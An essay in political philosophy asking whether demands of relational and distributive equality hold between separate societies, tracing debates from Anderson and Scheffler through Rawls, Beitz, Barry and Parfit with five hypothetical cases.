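# Whether Relational Equality Holds Between Separate Societies

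## Equality as a distribution and equality as a relation

Egalitarianism is the view that a just society must make its members equal in some respect that matters. Few philosophers now deny basic equality, the claim that all human beings have the same moral worth. Egalitarians also want laws, economies and customs to produce a further kind of equality, but they disagree about which kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) divides the field into two main strands. Distributive egalitarians want people to have equal amounts of some good, such as income, resources or welfare. Relational egalitarians want people to relate to one another as equals, without hierarchies of rank, power or status. Some writers call this second ideal "social equality".

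Most of this work concerns the members of a single society, usually a state. Yet people in different states constantly affect one another. The philosopher Rekha Nath, in *On the scope and grounds of social equality*, gives the example of Bangladeshi workers who sew clothes that an American company sells to Australians. These people may owe one another some kind of equality, or only decent treatment. The same question arises about peoples who have never dealt with each other.

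### Anderson and Scheffler on the point of equality

By the late 1990s one distributive theory dominated academic writing on equality. Its proponents, including Ronald Dworkin, Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen, thought society should compensate people for bad luck they did nothing to cause, such as meagre talents, bad parents or illness, but not for the results of their own choices. They disagreed mostly about what to equalise. Dworkin favoured resources, Arneson favoured opportunities for welfare, and Cohen favoured a mixture of resources, opportunities for welfare and people's internal capacities.

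Elizabeth Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, called this theory luck egalitarianism and attacked it. She argued that it lets a person who gambles badly lose everything and have no claim to help from others. Those who do have a claim must show how poorly nature has endowed them, which she compared to the Poor Laws, under which people got help only by accepting an inferior status. She also argued that the theory had little to offer people who had campaigned for equality. Gay men and lesbians wanted to be open about who they were in public without fear, and disabled people wanted buildings they could enter. Money alone would not have given either group what it wanted.

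Anderson began her own account with the social orders that egalitarian movements had opposed, which ranked human beings by worth and let those at the top beat, exclude, command or despise those below. She argued that equality aims to end oppression, which people impose on one another, and "to create a community in which people stand in relations of equality to others". She defined two people as equals when each accepts a duty to justify their actions by principles that the other could accept, and when both take consultation, reciprocity and recognition for granted.

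A country could pay every adult the same income and still divide its people by birth into a high caste and a low one. Members of the low caste might be barred from holding office or marrying upward. They might have to step off the pavement when a member of the high caste approaches, and have no court to hear their complaint if he strikes them. Someone who cares only about equal incomes would find nothing to correct in this country, but a relational egalitarian would find almost everything to correct, even if low-caste people had come to feel content. Anderson made that point about racially segregated schools in a reply to critics, which Nath cites. She argued that segregation branded black pupils as inferiors, which would have been wrong even if no pupil had felt inferior.

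People can relate as equals while having unequal shares, too. Anderson wants everyone to have access to enough to escape oppression and to function as a human being, as a worker and as a citizen, but she does not want equal incomes for their own sake. Enough means an equal share of some things, such as votes, but not of everything. Standing as an equal in the United States takes literacy in English, she writes, but not a doctorate in literature, and it takes decent food but not a gourmet's table. Unequal wealth becomes objectionable when it leaves some people living at the mercy of others.

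Samuel Scheffler restated the relational view in "What Is Egalitarianism?" (2003). According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Is Good Luck Unfair?*, he argued that equality opposes oppression, inherited status, caste, class privilege and undemocratic power, not luck, and that the distribution of resources is important but secondary. He gave the example of a dictator who imposes an economic system that treats people as equals in exactly Dworkin's sense. The country would still not be an egalitarian political community. In later work, which Nath quotes, Scheffler located the value of equality in relationships that are "unstructured by differences of rank, power, or status", at least in certain crucial respects. The qualification matters because he accepts that most of social life involves some hierarchy.

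Dworkin replied that a society of equals must aim at an equal stake as well as an equal voice and equal status, and that none of these is more fundamental than the others. He has a point, since the caste country and the autocracy show that equal shares are not sufficient for a society of equals, but not that shares matter only through their effects on standing. This makes three positions, counting Dworkin's view that shares and relations both matter in their own right. If equality applies across borders at all, a gap in wealth between societies is already a ground of complaint on Dworkin's view, while on Scheffler's someone has to explain how the gap affects the way people stand to one another.

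Distributive egalitarians might try to dissolve the dispute by treating status as one more good to share out equally. *The Nature and Distinctiveness of Social Equality* (Fourie, Schuppert and Wallimann-Helmer) lists a similar good, political power, alongside opportunities for welfare among the things that egalitarians have proposed to equalise. Scheffler (2014), in *The Practice of Equality*, denies that the relational view is merely a variant of the distributive one, and a change to the caste country gives him some support. If the castes swapped places every month, each person would have the same amount of high and low status over a year, yet on any given day half the population would still step off the pavement for the other half. Distributive egalitarians can handle this case by requiring equal status at every moment, but the reason for that requirement seems to come from the relational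 ideal.

Relational egalitarians also disagree about what a society of equals is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes. Some hold that all its members must relate as equals. Others hold only that those who do relate must do so as equals, so a recluse who deals with nobody does not violate the requirement. Still others look to people's dispositions, or require that nobody have the power to subordinate anyone else. These versions mostly have the same implications within one country, since its inhabitants can hardly avoid one another, but their implications may differ for people who live apart.

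### Content, ground and scope

So far the dispute has been about the content of equality, meaning what it demands. This is easily confused with the ground and scope of those demands. The ground of a demand is the fact that makes it arise between particular people, such as their living under one government or working in one economy. Its scope is the set of people between whom it holds. Nath distinguishes ground from scope and observes that writers on relational equality had said little about scope and even less about ground.

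The ground of equality, together with the facts, determines its scope. If equality arises because people live under a common government, its scope ends where that government's authority ends. If it arises because they produce things together, it extends as far as their supply chains. If it arises simply because they are persons, it includes everyone. The scope does not determine the ground in turn, since the claim that equality holds among fellow citizens identifies who owes it but not why. Because legal citizenship has no moral weight of its own, Nath argues, it must stand in for other facts about sharing a state. The next question is whether those facts also hold between people who do not share one.

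Anderson is definite about the content of equality but leaves its ground and scope open. For most of her article, she discusses what citizens owe one another as people who jointly uphold a democratic state. When she reaches the division of labour, she switches to "workers" and explains the change in a footnote. The economy has become global, she writes, so we have obligations to fellow workers in virtually every part of the world, and an egalitarian may assess the international division of labour. She adds that we have humanitarian obligations to everyone, then drops the subject for lack of space. This leaves her with two possible grounds for equality, shared citizenship and joint production, which differ enormously in scope.

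### Two meanings of "relational"

Philosophers use "relational" both for a view about the content of equality and for a view about its ground, which has caused much confusion. Relational equality concerns content and holds that people should relate as equals. Relationism concerns ground and holds that demands of equality arise only between people who already stand in some particular relation, such as common citizenship, trade or subjection to the same laws. A relationist may want only equal incomes, and someone who wants people to relate as equals may deny that this demand depends on any prior tie.

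Thomas Nagel is a good example of the first possibility. Anderson counted him among the luck egalitarians in 1999, and in 2005 he argued that demands of distributive equality arise only among people who share a state. The four combinations, with a holder or a possible holder of each, are these:

| | A prior relation is necessary (relationism) | No prior relation is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| **Distributive equality** | Nagel in 2005 | Possible holder: a luck egalitarian who applies the theory to everyone alive |
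| **Relational equality** | Nath; Anderson, on the most natural reading | Possible holder: someone who thinks that equal moral worth by itself forbids anyone to rank above or dominate anyone else |

Luck egalitarianism extends easily to the whole world. Luck egalitarians start from the idea that nobody deserves the accidents of birth, and Anderson includes a person's place of birth among the accidents they have in mind. Arneson, in a passage Anderson quotes, gives the job of compensating the unlucky to "society", so a luck egalitarian could limit compensation to people within a country's borders, but would need a reason other than luck for doing so.

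Two readings explain how people could owe each other relational equality without already having a relationship. The demand may be conditional, requiring people to treat anyone they come to deal with as an equal. It would then bind them in advance, much as the duty to keep promises binds someone who has not yet made one. Or the demand may concern power, forbidding anyone to be in a position to rule another at will, whether or not the two have met. Either reading can start from Anderson's view that claims to social and political equality rest on the equal moral worth of all persons, although she develops those claims for citizens.

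The conditional reading is very close to relationism. On both views, strangers who never meet don't have to do anything for each other. They differ on whether meeting would create the demand for equality or only give an existing demand something to apply to. This difference could matter to people deciding whether to meet, since someone already bound to treat anyone they meet as an equal may need a better reason for turning a stranger away.

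### Statism, cosmopolitanism and humanitarian duty

Statism is the view that demands of equality hold only among members of the same state. Cosmopolitanism, in this debate, is the view that they hold among all persons. Both are views about scope, and neither settles why the demands hold. One cosmopolitan may appeal to common humanity, while another may be a relationist who thinks that the world economy now ties everyone together and who would give up the claim if those ties dissolved. Intermediate views are also possible. Nath argues that if demands of relational equality can arise between fellow citizens, they can also arise between foreigners. How much they require would then depend on the circumstances.

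Statists usually think that people owe foreigners something. They can accept a humanitarian duty to relieve severe deprivation, such as famine and disease, which are Anderson's examples. Richer people have met this duty once others have enough, however much richer they still are. The gap between a wealthy country and a starving one is a poor test of whether equality applies across borders, because statists and cosmopolitans will both condemn it. Nath therefore asks whether unequal relations between foreigners are objectionable even when nobody involved is severely deprived.

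Humanitarians and Anderson mean different things by "enough". For a humanitarian, people have enough when they are clear of severe deprivation, which one can usually judge without knowing what anyone else has. For Anderson, people have enough when they can avoid oppression and function as equals in their society, and what this takes varies with local customs. Someone whose coat keeps out the cold but who is ashamed to wear it in public may therefore have enough in the humanitarian sense but too little in Anderson's.

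### Two societies, five cases

Suppose two societies, A and B, have the same number of members. Each member of A has resources worth 200, in arbitrary units, and each member of B has resources worth 100. Suppose also that 100 is enough in the humanitarian sense, that people within each society relate as equals, and that neither society got its resources by robbing the other. These facts stay fixed while only the connection between A and B changes.

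1. Neither society knows that the other exists.
2. Each knows of the other and leaves it alone. Sailors from A have sighted B's coast, and sailors from B have sighted A's, and nothing has come of it.
3. They trade. A's members buy cloth from B's and sell them tools, and either side may stop when it likes.
4. A common body makes rules of property and commerce and enforces them on the members of both societies, and nobody can opt out.
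5. They have no dealings, but A could intervene in B at will, by seizing a harbour, say, or replacing B's government. B could do nothing of the kind to A. A has never used this power.

In cases 1 to 4 neither society has the power that A has in case 5.

Equality can concern a distribution or a relation, so each case raises two questions: whether the gap between 200 and 100 is objectionable, and whether the members of A and B fail to stand to one another as equals. The answers can differ within a single case. Someone who objects to the gap in all five cases holds that distributive equality requires no relation. Someone who objects in none of them may be a statist, or may not care about distributive equality even within a single society. Anyone whose answer changes between cases has to say which new fact changed it: awareness, added in case 2; exchange, added in case 3; or enforcement, added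 in case 4.

Case 5 departs from that series. It has neither trade nor common rules, and it adds domination, which is subjection to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not the other ever uses it. Anderson holds that people who live at the mercy of others are not their equals, but she says this about members of one society. The members of A and B have no common institutions, and no dealings in which A's members could show contempt or B's could defer.

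## 1971 to 1983: Rawls's closed society and Beitz's case for global equality

The modern argument about equality between societies began as a criticism of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), by the American philosopher John Rawls, which is almost entirely about equality within one society. Rawls proposed principles for judging a society's basic structure, meaning the main political and economic institutions that shape people's prospects, such as the constitution, the market and the law of property. He argued that everyone should have the same basic liberties, and that inequalities of wealth and position must be attached to positions open to everyone under fair equality of opportunity and must be to the greatest benefit of the worst off. He called the second of these conditions on inequality the difference principle.

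Suppose a society could arrange its economy so that everybody has 100, half the people have 200 and half have 120, or half have 300 and half have 110. The difference principle selects the second arrangement, because the worst off have more there than under either alternative. The third has the largest total, but the rich would gain at the expense of the poor.

Rawls defended his principles with a thought experiment he called the original position. People choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, talents or aims, or how developed their society is. Any of them might turn out to be among the worst off, so nobody can tailor the principles to favor the privileged.

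### Rawls's closed society

Rawls worked out these principles for what he called a "self-contained national community". He regarded a society as a cooperative venture for mutual advantage, in which people produce more together than they could apart but disagree about how to divide what they produce. Principles of justice settle that disagreement. Where people do not cooperate, they have no joint product to divide and no common institutions to judge. If each country is a separate venture, distributive justice applies only within countries.

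Rawls treated the closed society as a special case and left relations between states for later in the book. There he imagined another original position, whose members represent different nations living in normal human circumstances. They don't know which nation they represent, so none can exploit its strength. Rawls expected them to choose the familiar rules of international law: self-determination, non-intervention, the keeping of treaties, a right of self-defence and limits on conduct in war. These rules treat nations as equals in sovereignty, but none of them limits how much richer one nation may be than another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice*, Rawls was much less of a reformer on international justice than on domestic justice.

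His principles therefore give no grounds for objecting to the gap between 200 and 100 in the cases above where the two societies are ignorant of each other, keep apart or trade a little. In case 5 they forbid A from seizing B's harbour but not from having the power to do so. Case 4 fits the theory badly, because two peoples living under one enforced law of property look more like a single society with one basic structure.

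Some readers noticed the gap in the theory almost immediately. In 1974 the developing countries won a United Nations declaration that called for a "new international economic order". Famine in East Bengal had already led the philosopher Peter Singer to argue that people must prevent such suffering when they can do so without giving up anything of comparable importance. Beitz (2018) points out in *Fifty Years of Global Justice* that Singer did not present this as a matter of distributive justice. Like any humanitarian duty, the one he argued for ends once everyone has enough.

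Charles Beitz, an American political theorist, wanted a principle that would still apply at that point. He made his case in a 1975 article and expanded it in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). Without defending Rawls's theory, he argued that anyone who accepts it within a country has to accept something like it for the world. He offered two arguments, one of which grants Rawls's assumption that countries are self-sufficient.

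### The resource argument

A society's prosperity comes partly from its members' work and organisation and partly from its natural resources. Rawls's domestic principles deal with the products of cooperation. But Beitz observed that nobody made these resources, and that some peoples happen to have much more of them than others. The representatives in Rawls's international original position would not know how rich in resources their country was. Beitz concluded that they would agree to a resource redistribution principle, which would give each society a fair chance to build just institutions and an economy able to meet its members' basic needs.

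Rawls had made a similar argument about natural talents, which nobody deserves. Critics answer that a talent is part of the person who has it, so interfering with its use interferes with the person. Beitz thought this objection might have some force for talents but had none for resources. People cannot take pride in a diamond deposit under the garden the way a pianist takes pride in playing the *Appassionata*. Diamonds belong to nobody until someone takes them, and where they are scarce, whoever takes them leaves less for everyone else and owes the others a justification.

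Beitz argued that self-sufficient societies can have claims on each other over natural resources. Someone might object that all duties of justice come from cooperation, but Beitz answered that this confuses the products of cooperation with resources such as ore, which exist without it. Rawls himself recognised natural duties that bind people whether or not they share institutions, so he could not rule out a claim merely because the claimant is an outsider.

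Beitz was less clear about how much the principle requires. Its stated purpose is to enable each society to support just institutions and meet basic needs, which B, with 100 for each member, may already be able to do. Yet he also described its underlying idea as each person having an equal initial claim to a share of the world's resources, with departures allowed if they most benefit those who get less. The two versions can require very different transfers. Suppose land and minerals account for 120 of the 200 that each member of A has, and for 40 of the 100 that each member of B has. Equal shares of natural wealth would be 80 each, so each member of A would hand over 40, leaving 160 per member in A and 140 in B. If land and minerals instead accounted for 50 per member in both societies, A would owe nothing and the whole gap would remain.

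This verdict is the same in all five cases, since trade, a common law and a powerful navy do not change where the minerals are. The argument therefore covers societies that have no dealings with each other. Case 1 is harder for it, because Beitz's complaint is against people who exclude others from resources, and A can hardly exclude people who do not know that its coast exists. Case 2 is easier, because sailors have sighted the two coasts and A's members now hold their land against people who could ask why they should have it. Refusing to trade does not settle that question, since two peoples who agree to separate must still decide who keeps which land.

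### The interdependence argument

Beitz then dropped the assumption of self-sufficiency, which he thought plainly false. He also loosened Rawls's idea of cooperation. The slaves of ancient Greece did not cooperate willingly and may have gained nothing from their city, yet its treatment of them was surely unjust. Beitz concluded that the word "cooperation" should not be taken literally, and his argument runs as follows:

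1. Requirements of distributive justice apply wherever people's activity together produces benefits or burdens that would not otherwise exist.
2. International trade and investment produce such benefits and burdens.
3. The borders of states therefore do not mark the limits of social cooperation.
4. People who choose principles for a scheme of cooperation must not know their place in it, so in a global scheme they must not know their nationality.
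5. Ignorance of nationality gives them no reason to choose differently, so if they would choose the difference principle for a country, they would choose it for the world.

For the second step, Beitz pointed to companies that moved capital to wherever labour was cheaper, and to the international bodies and agreements that governed exchange rates and tariffs. He also included the legal rules that give each government exclusive control of its territory and forbid others to intervene. In 1975 he had suggested that the argument depended on showing that the world economy harms poor countries. In 1979 he called that suggestion excessive, because the benefits and burdens have to fall on somebody, and this alone raises the question of how to divide them fairly.

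The resulting principle compares persons and requires the greatest improvement for the worst-off people in the world. It would therefore also condemn inequalities inside poor countries that did not benefit those people. Payments from rich states to poor ones might be a convenient way to satisfy it, or only a second-best way.

One worry is that any trade at all would then trigger the full demand. Beitz imagined two just, self-sufficient societies, one much richer than the other, that begin to exchange apples for pears. He agreed that this would not oblige the richer society to share all its wealth, nearly all of which it had produced at home. But he doubted that the principle applies only to the gains from trade, because of what that would imply within a country. People in a close-knit region of the United States may cooperate far more with each other than with other Americans, and he found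 it implausible that this would entitle them to keep their wealth, especially as the rich may be concentrated in such regions. He suggested that trading fruit is voluntary and has little effect on people's lives, whereas a country's economic institutions shape the lives of all its members whether they consent or not. He proposed that the difference principle comes fully into force above some threshold of interdependence and that much weaker principles hold below it, though he did not claim that this entirely solved the problem.

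The threshold changes the argument more than Beitz acknowledged. He began from the benefits and burdens that people produce together, but his argument now depends mainly on whether they can escape the rules under which they produce them. A threshold also gives a rich society a reason to keep its ties to a poor one weak, since it could avoid a large obligation by trading slightly less.

The interdependence argument supports no global difference principle in case 3, since either side can freely stop trading, but it supports applying the principle in full in case 4. In cases 1, 2 and 5 it supports no demand at all, though the resource argument still does. Beitz would want to know more about case 3, however, because a country with a single export crop may be formally free to stop selling it and yet face ruin if it does. The partner that would lose less by ending the trade can dictate terms by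 threatening to end it. If B depended on selling cloth to A in this way, its freedom to stop would mean little, and case 3 would begin to resemble case 4.

### Brian Barry's objection

Brian Barry, a British political philosopher, had noted in 1973 that making the original position global would not change the principles chosen in it. But in "Humanity and Justice in Global Perspective" (1982) he rejected Beitz's reason for making it global. In a passage that Beitz quotes, Barry wrote that justice of Rawls's kind "arises not from simple exchange". He thought it arises when people provide public goods that all of them enjoy, or join in arrangements like insurance, in which each helps the others in bad times and can expect the same. On this view, trade between two countries, however extensive, involves neither. Barry thought the United Nations and the World Bank were too rudimentary to change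 this. He also thought a true global scheme of mutual aid would fail the test of reciprocity, which requires that all parties can expect to benefit, because rich countries would almost certainly lose by a plan that insured everyone in the world against economic misfortune.

On this account, the trade in case 3 creates no demand for equality, and the common body in case 4 creates one only if members of both A and B can expect to gain from it. Cases 1, 2 and 5 contain no reciprocity. Barry aimed to show that reciprocity is too narrow a basis for distributive justice, and he did not conclude that the gap is acceptable. Beitz thought Barry's later theory would lead to much the same view of the world as his own.

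Barry's point about exchange is sound, and Beitz had conceded most of it in the case of the apples and pears, but it is a weaker objection to an argument that rests on common institutions. Christian Barry and Laura Valentini, in *Egalitarian challenges to global egalitarianism* (2009), agree that two parties who trade now and then are not cooperating in the relevant sense, but hold that people cooperate when they interact under stable rules that most of them know and follow. Such rules already govern world trade, money and the rights of states. They also object to making mutual benefit a condition of justice. If a small elite designed a country's rules for its own profit, the condition would exempt the country from egalitarian criticism, even though such countries have some of the worst inequalities.

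Beitz added that the same doubt arises within a country, where rich citizens might also lose by sharing a scheme with poor ones. Rawls does not let the rich bargain from their present advantage. He asks what equal moral persons would accept, starting from equality. Beitz asked why, if that is the right starting point within a country, it should not also be the right one between countries.

### From cooperation to persons

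This reply also affects Beitz's own theory, because if the equal standing of persons explains why the bargaining must start from equality, then the volume of trade explains very little. Beitz changed his mind in *Cosmopolitan ideals and national sentiment* (1983) and grounded global equality in what Rawls calls the moral powers: the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of a good life. People have these powers whoever they trade with. In an afterword to the 1999 edition of his book, Beitz said that justifying international principles does not depend on how much societies interact or on the details of their institutions.

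*The Boundary of Justice and the Justice of Boundaries* (Tan 2006) presents Beitz's argument as a claim that nobody should be disadvantaged by an accident such as their country of birth. This reading fits Beitz's 1983 position better than his 1979 one. In the 1979 argument, the accident of birth mattered mainly among people who already shared a scheme of cooperation, with natural resources as the exception. By 1983 Beitz no longer needed that restriction. The philosopher Thomas Pogge published his own globalised version of Rawls in 1989.

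The new ground has an advantage for anyone who thinks the old one makes the demand for equality too easy to escape. Suppose that A and B live under the common body of case 4, and A's members abolish it because they are tired of paying. If the demand rests on cooperation, it ends when the cooperation does, though A's members may still owe something for natural resources and past dealings. If it rests on the moral powers of B's members, it remains, because they have the same powers after the separation.

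The step from moral powers to equal shares still needs defending. Statists also accept basic equality, so they can agree that B's members have both moral powers but deny that this gives them a place in the original position. They may reserve places for people who will live under the institutions in question. Beitz has to show that everyone with the powers belongs there. His best argument is that reserving places for fellow members takes for granted the existing borders, which someone might want to challenge.

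One could also accept the moral powers as the ground of equality but try to limit equality to members of the same state, by arguing that people develop these powers only through its institutions. Kollár (2008), in *Global Justice between Justification and Feasibility*, considers a version of this view and denies that it justifies confining justice to one country. The view seems to confuse how people acquire the powers with what the powers entitle them to. B's members have the powers no less than A's members do, even though they acquired them in B.

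### Whether a principle needs institutions

The most serious challenge to Beitz's later position is that principles of justice need institutions to apply to. On one reading, this means that nobody can enforce a global principle without a world government. Beitz considered that objection in 1979, when the United Nations could not persuade rich countries to give even 0.75 per cent of their national product in development aid. He replied that an ideal fails only if the obstacles to it are unalterable, and that people can build institutions over time. Tan adds that what justice demands and how to secure compliance are separate questions. Unless a duty can exist without anyone to enforce it, we cannot say that rich countries fail in a duty when they miss the United Nations' aid target.

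The objection is harder to answer if it means that a global principle would have no subject. Rawls's principles apply to institutions, and if A and B share none, nothing exists between them that could be just or unjust. Beitz concedes much of this in the afterword, where he writes that in a world with little trade, no international economic institutions and only rudimentary international law, principles of global distributive justice would be of no "practical interest". He now assumes that, given the extent of people's social and economic relations, some basic structure is bound to exist, and asks what would make it acceptable to free and equal persons. On this view, relations are no longer the ground of equality, but without them there would be nothing to regulate.

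This allows two interpretations of the later theory. On the first, persons have a claim to equality only under whatever institutions they come to share, as in the conditional demand described earlier. A and B in case 1 then violate no demand, and the gap of 100 between them is not an injustice. On the second, persons have a claim that such institutions should exist, so A must help to create them as soon as it learns of B. Beitz's remarks in 1999 support the first, conditional interpretation.

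Even so, A's members could not easily escape the principle by separating, because in the same afterword Beitz holds that choices about which institutions to establish must take impartial account of everyone they affect. Deciding to dissolve a common body, or never to form one, is such a choice, and it affects B's members. A's members would have to justify the separation to them, and B's members' loss of their share would count against it. Two societies that keep apart can also have common institutions. If each respects the other's coast as a settled rule, they share a rule about who controls which territory, and in 1979 Beitz had counted such rules as part of the world's economic structure. A principle clearly has nothing to apply to only when the societies are completely ignorant of each other, as in case 1.

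On the conditional interpretation, then, the gap is open to criticism in cases 3 and 4 and probably in case 2. In case 5, whether it is open to criticism depends on whether A's restraint follows a rule that B can rely on. On the stronger interpretation, the gap is open to criticism in all five cases, though nobody could be at fault for it in case 1. A's wealth could justify the gap only if it made B's poorest members better off than they would otherwise be, and it cannot do that while the two societies have no contact.

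Many people will still feel that they may look after their own people first. Beitz allowed that this feeling has some basis, since a morality that left no room for personal commitments would ask too much of anyone. But he thought it supports far less favour to compatriots than most people suppose. Most citizens of a modern state are strangers to one another, unlike members of a family. People are not entitled to refuse to do great good for others merely to avoid a small sacrifice. And a sacrifice that a whole country shares fairly is easier to bear than one that leaves an individual worse off than his neighbours.

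All of these arguments are about how much people have. Suppose that in case 5, A transferred 50 to B for each of its own members, so that everyone in both societies had 150. Beitz's global difference principle, taken as a rule about income and wealth, would require no further change, but A would still have the power to intervene in B at will.

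## 1989 to 2002: inequality without contact, and Rawls and Pogge on inequality between peoples

When Beitz gave up interdependence as the ground of global equality, he still assumed that people in different societies have some dealings with one another. The British philosopher Derek Parfit removed that assumption in *Equality or Priority?* (1995), a lecture he gave in 1991. He imagined a population in two halves, neither aware that the other exists, perhaps because nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic. In one state of this Divided World, half the people are at 100 and half are at 200. In the other state, everyone is at 140.

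Parfit's numbers measure how well off people are, so each extra unit is an equal benefit to whoever gets it. The numbers for A and B measure resources, which usually do more good to the poor than to the rich. Apart from that, the unequal state is the same as case 1. People in it average 150, against 140 in the equal state. Moving from the unequal state to the equal one would give 40 to each member of the poorer half and take 60 from each member of the richer half, so a utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of benefits, would oppose it. Some people will still think the equal state better, and Parfit asked how they could explain this.

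### Telic and deontic egalitarians

The usual objections to inequality don't apply in the Divided World, because nobody in the poorer half envies the richer half, loses self-respect by the comparison or falls under its power. Anyone who thinks the unequal state is worse because of its inequality must therefore believe that inequality is bad in itself, a view Parfit called telic egalitarianism. Most telic egalitarians also want people to be better off, so they have to judge whether equality is worth an average loss of 10, and Parfit thought they had no principled way to weigh the two values. They also can't easily limit their concern to one society. If it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others, it should not matter where or when those people live, so it would be bad even that Inca peasants were worse off than people are today.

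If a disaster brought the richer half of the Divided World down to 100, everyone would be equally badly off. Nobody would have gained, and the poorer half would not know what had happened. Telic egalitarians must still say that the disaster made the world better in one way, which many people find absurd. Parfit named this the Levelling Down Objection. He also pointed out that someone could prefer an equal state in which the poorer half gains and the richer half loses without valuing equality, by holding that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. On his figures, each unit gained would have to count for more than one and a half times as much as each unit lost.

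Deontic egalitarians believe that people should sometimes aim for equality, but not because inequality is bad in itself. They usually object that unequal treatment is unjust, and injustice requires that someone has done wrong. In the Divided World nobody produced the gap or deliberately maintained it, so they have nothing to object to. Parfit tested their view with a smaller case, in which people are about to hand out goods equally when a gust of wind scatters the goods unequally. Some deontic egalitarians would see no reason to collect the goods and start again, since no one has treated anyone unfairly.

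Many deontic views hold that people owe equal shares only to those who cooperate with them, or only to members of their own community. Parfit thought this restriction had "immense importance", because the greatest inequalities are between communities. An egalitarian who accepts the restriction may favour less global redistribution than a utilitarian does.

Relational egalitarians agree with deontic egalitarians about the Divided World. Parfit discussed a position close to theirs, Nagel's claim that equality is a condition of the right kind of relations among a society's members. He replied that on this view, equality in how well off people are matters for its effects, not for itself. Relational egalitarians can accept this, since they never claimed that equal amounts matter in themselves. The two halves of the Divided World have no relations in either state, so no one in one half is the superior,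 inferior or equal of anyone in the other, and the two states are alike by the relational standard. Someone who thinks egalitarian relations are worth creating might regret their absence, but would regret it just as much with both halves at 140 as with one at 100 and the other at 200.

The resemblance is limited, because deontic egalitarians ask how a gap came about and who is responsible for it, whereas relational egalitarians ask how people now stand to one another. Suppose that in case 5, A's power to seize B's harbour comes only from A's luck in having good timber for ships. A deontic egalitarian who cares only about inequalities that people wrongfully produce has no objection, but a relational egalitarian may still object that B's members live at A's mercy.

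Relational egalitarians can also answer Parfit's argument against limiting the scope of equality. He thought it coherent but implausible to say that inequality is bad in itself only between connected groups, because it would be a strange coincidence if inequality stopped being bad exactly where it stopped having bad effects. This is a good argument against someone who objects to the gap as such. But relational egalitarians have no coincidence to explain, because they object to one person's rank or power over another, which can't exist between people who are wholly unconnected.

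### Rawls's duty of assistance

Rawls believed that some gaps between societies are acceptable even when the societies know each other well. He gave relations between states only a few pages in 1971, outlined a theory of them in a 1993 lecture, and developed it in full in *The Law of Peoples* (Rawls 1999). By "peoples" he meant societies that govern themselves, and he called a people well-ordered if it is liberal or "decent". A decent people is not liberal, but it respects human rights, does not attack others and gives its members a real part in political decisions, for instance by consulting the groups they belong to. Burdened societies are peaceful but lack the traditions, skills or resources to become well-ordered.

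Rawls held that well-ordered peoples have a duty to assist burdened ones. The target is a society that can manage its own affairs under liberal or decent institutions, and the duty ends once the society reaches it, even if the society is still relatively poor. Rawls compared this to the duty to save for later generations, which in his theory of domestic justice lasts only until just institutions are secure. A society may go on saving after that, but justice does not require it to. He doubted that great wealth was necessary for just institutions, or that money alone could create them.

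This argument depends on a claim about what makes countries rich. Rawls thought the main causes were political culture, the people's industry and honesty, and their population policy. He cited Japan, which had done very well with few resources, and Argentina, which had serious difficulties despite having many. He also relied on the economist Amartya Sen, who had studied four famines and concluded that a fall in food production need not be even a minor cause of famine. The governments concerned had failed to distribute what food there was. Rawls conjectured that almost every society, apart from marginal cases such as the Arctic Inuit, has enough resources to become well-ordered if it is governed sensibly. He therefore saw no need to discuss Beitz's resource redistribution principle at length.

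Rawls's duty of assistance requires more than famine relief, since it aims at working institutions, but like a humanitarian duty it stops at a threshold. If A and B are both well-ordered, A owes B no assistance, whether B's members have 100 each or rather less. Tasioulas, in *Global justice without end?*, agrees with Rawls that the principle should have a target and a cut-off, but argues that Rawls's target is too low, because a society can reach it by becoming merely decent.

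### Two peoples that grow apart

Rawls defended the cut-off with two examples. The first involves two liberal or decent countries of equal size and wealth. One industrialises and saves more, while the other prefers a "more pastoral and leisurely society" and stays as it is. Some decades later the first country is twice as rich. Growth of only 2 per cent a year would produce this gap in 35 years if the other country's wealth stood still. In the second example, both countries have high population growth and both give women equal justice. In one country women flourish in politics and business, and population growth gradually falls to zero. In the other, women freely hold religious and social values that favour large families, and population growth stays high. Again the first country becomes twice as rich.

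Both examples result in the same gap as the one between A and B. An egalitarian principle without a target would tax the richer country for as long as the other had less. Rawls found this unacceptable because both peoples were free and responsible and had made their own decisions.

Rawls's argument is more convincing about peoples than about persons. Many members of the pastoral country who are alive after 35 years were children, or not yet born, when it decided not to industrialise. They did not choose to have half as much as their neighbours. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls refused to let the class into which people are born settle their prospects, even though their parents' choices may have done much to determine that class. Pilapil (2019), in *John Rawls and distributive justice in a globalizing world*, observes that choice is central to Rawls's international theory but not to his domestic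 one. Rawls could answer that a people is an agent that lasts for generations and must bear the results of its own policies, since otherwise it will neglect its land and let its population grow too large. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether justice is owed to peoples or to persons.

The examples also show only that a gap may be acceptable if the poorer people brought it about by free choice from an equal start. Rawls inferred from them that no gap between well-ordered peoples calls for redistribution, including gaps that come from climate, minerals or old wars. Perhaps such factors never matter much once a people is well-ordered, but that claim depends on his view of the causes of wealth, not on the examples.

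### Hardship, stigma and unfair politics

Rawls thought inequality can matter even when people do not choose it. He gave three reasons for limiting inequality within a country and asked whether each applies between peoples. Beitz later drew up a longer list of reasons.

The simplest reason to reduce inequality is that doing so can relieve the suffering of the poor. Once the poor have enough to use their freedoms well and lead worthwhile lives, Rawls saw no further need to narrow the gap for this reason. The same holds between peoples when all of them have reached the target of the duty of assistance.

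Rawls's other two reasons are relational, because they concern how people stand to one another. A wide gap between rich and poor often leads some citizens to stigmatise others and treat them as inferiors, and it can let the rich dominate elections and the competition for good positions. A relational egalitarian could accept both reasons as they are.

Rawls granted that it would be unjust if the citizens of one country felt inferior to those of a richer one and had good reason to. But he held that these feelings are unjustified once each people has a liberal or decent government, because each people then decides for itself how much its wealth matters and can save more or borrow if it is dissatisfied.

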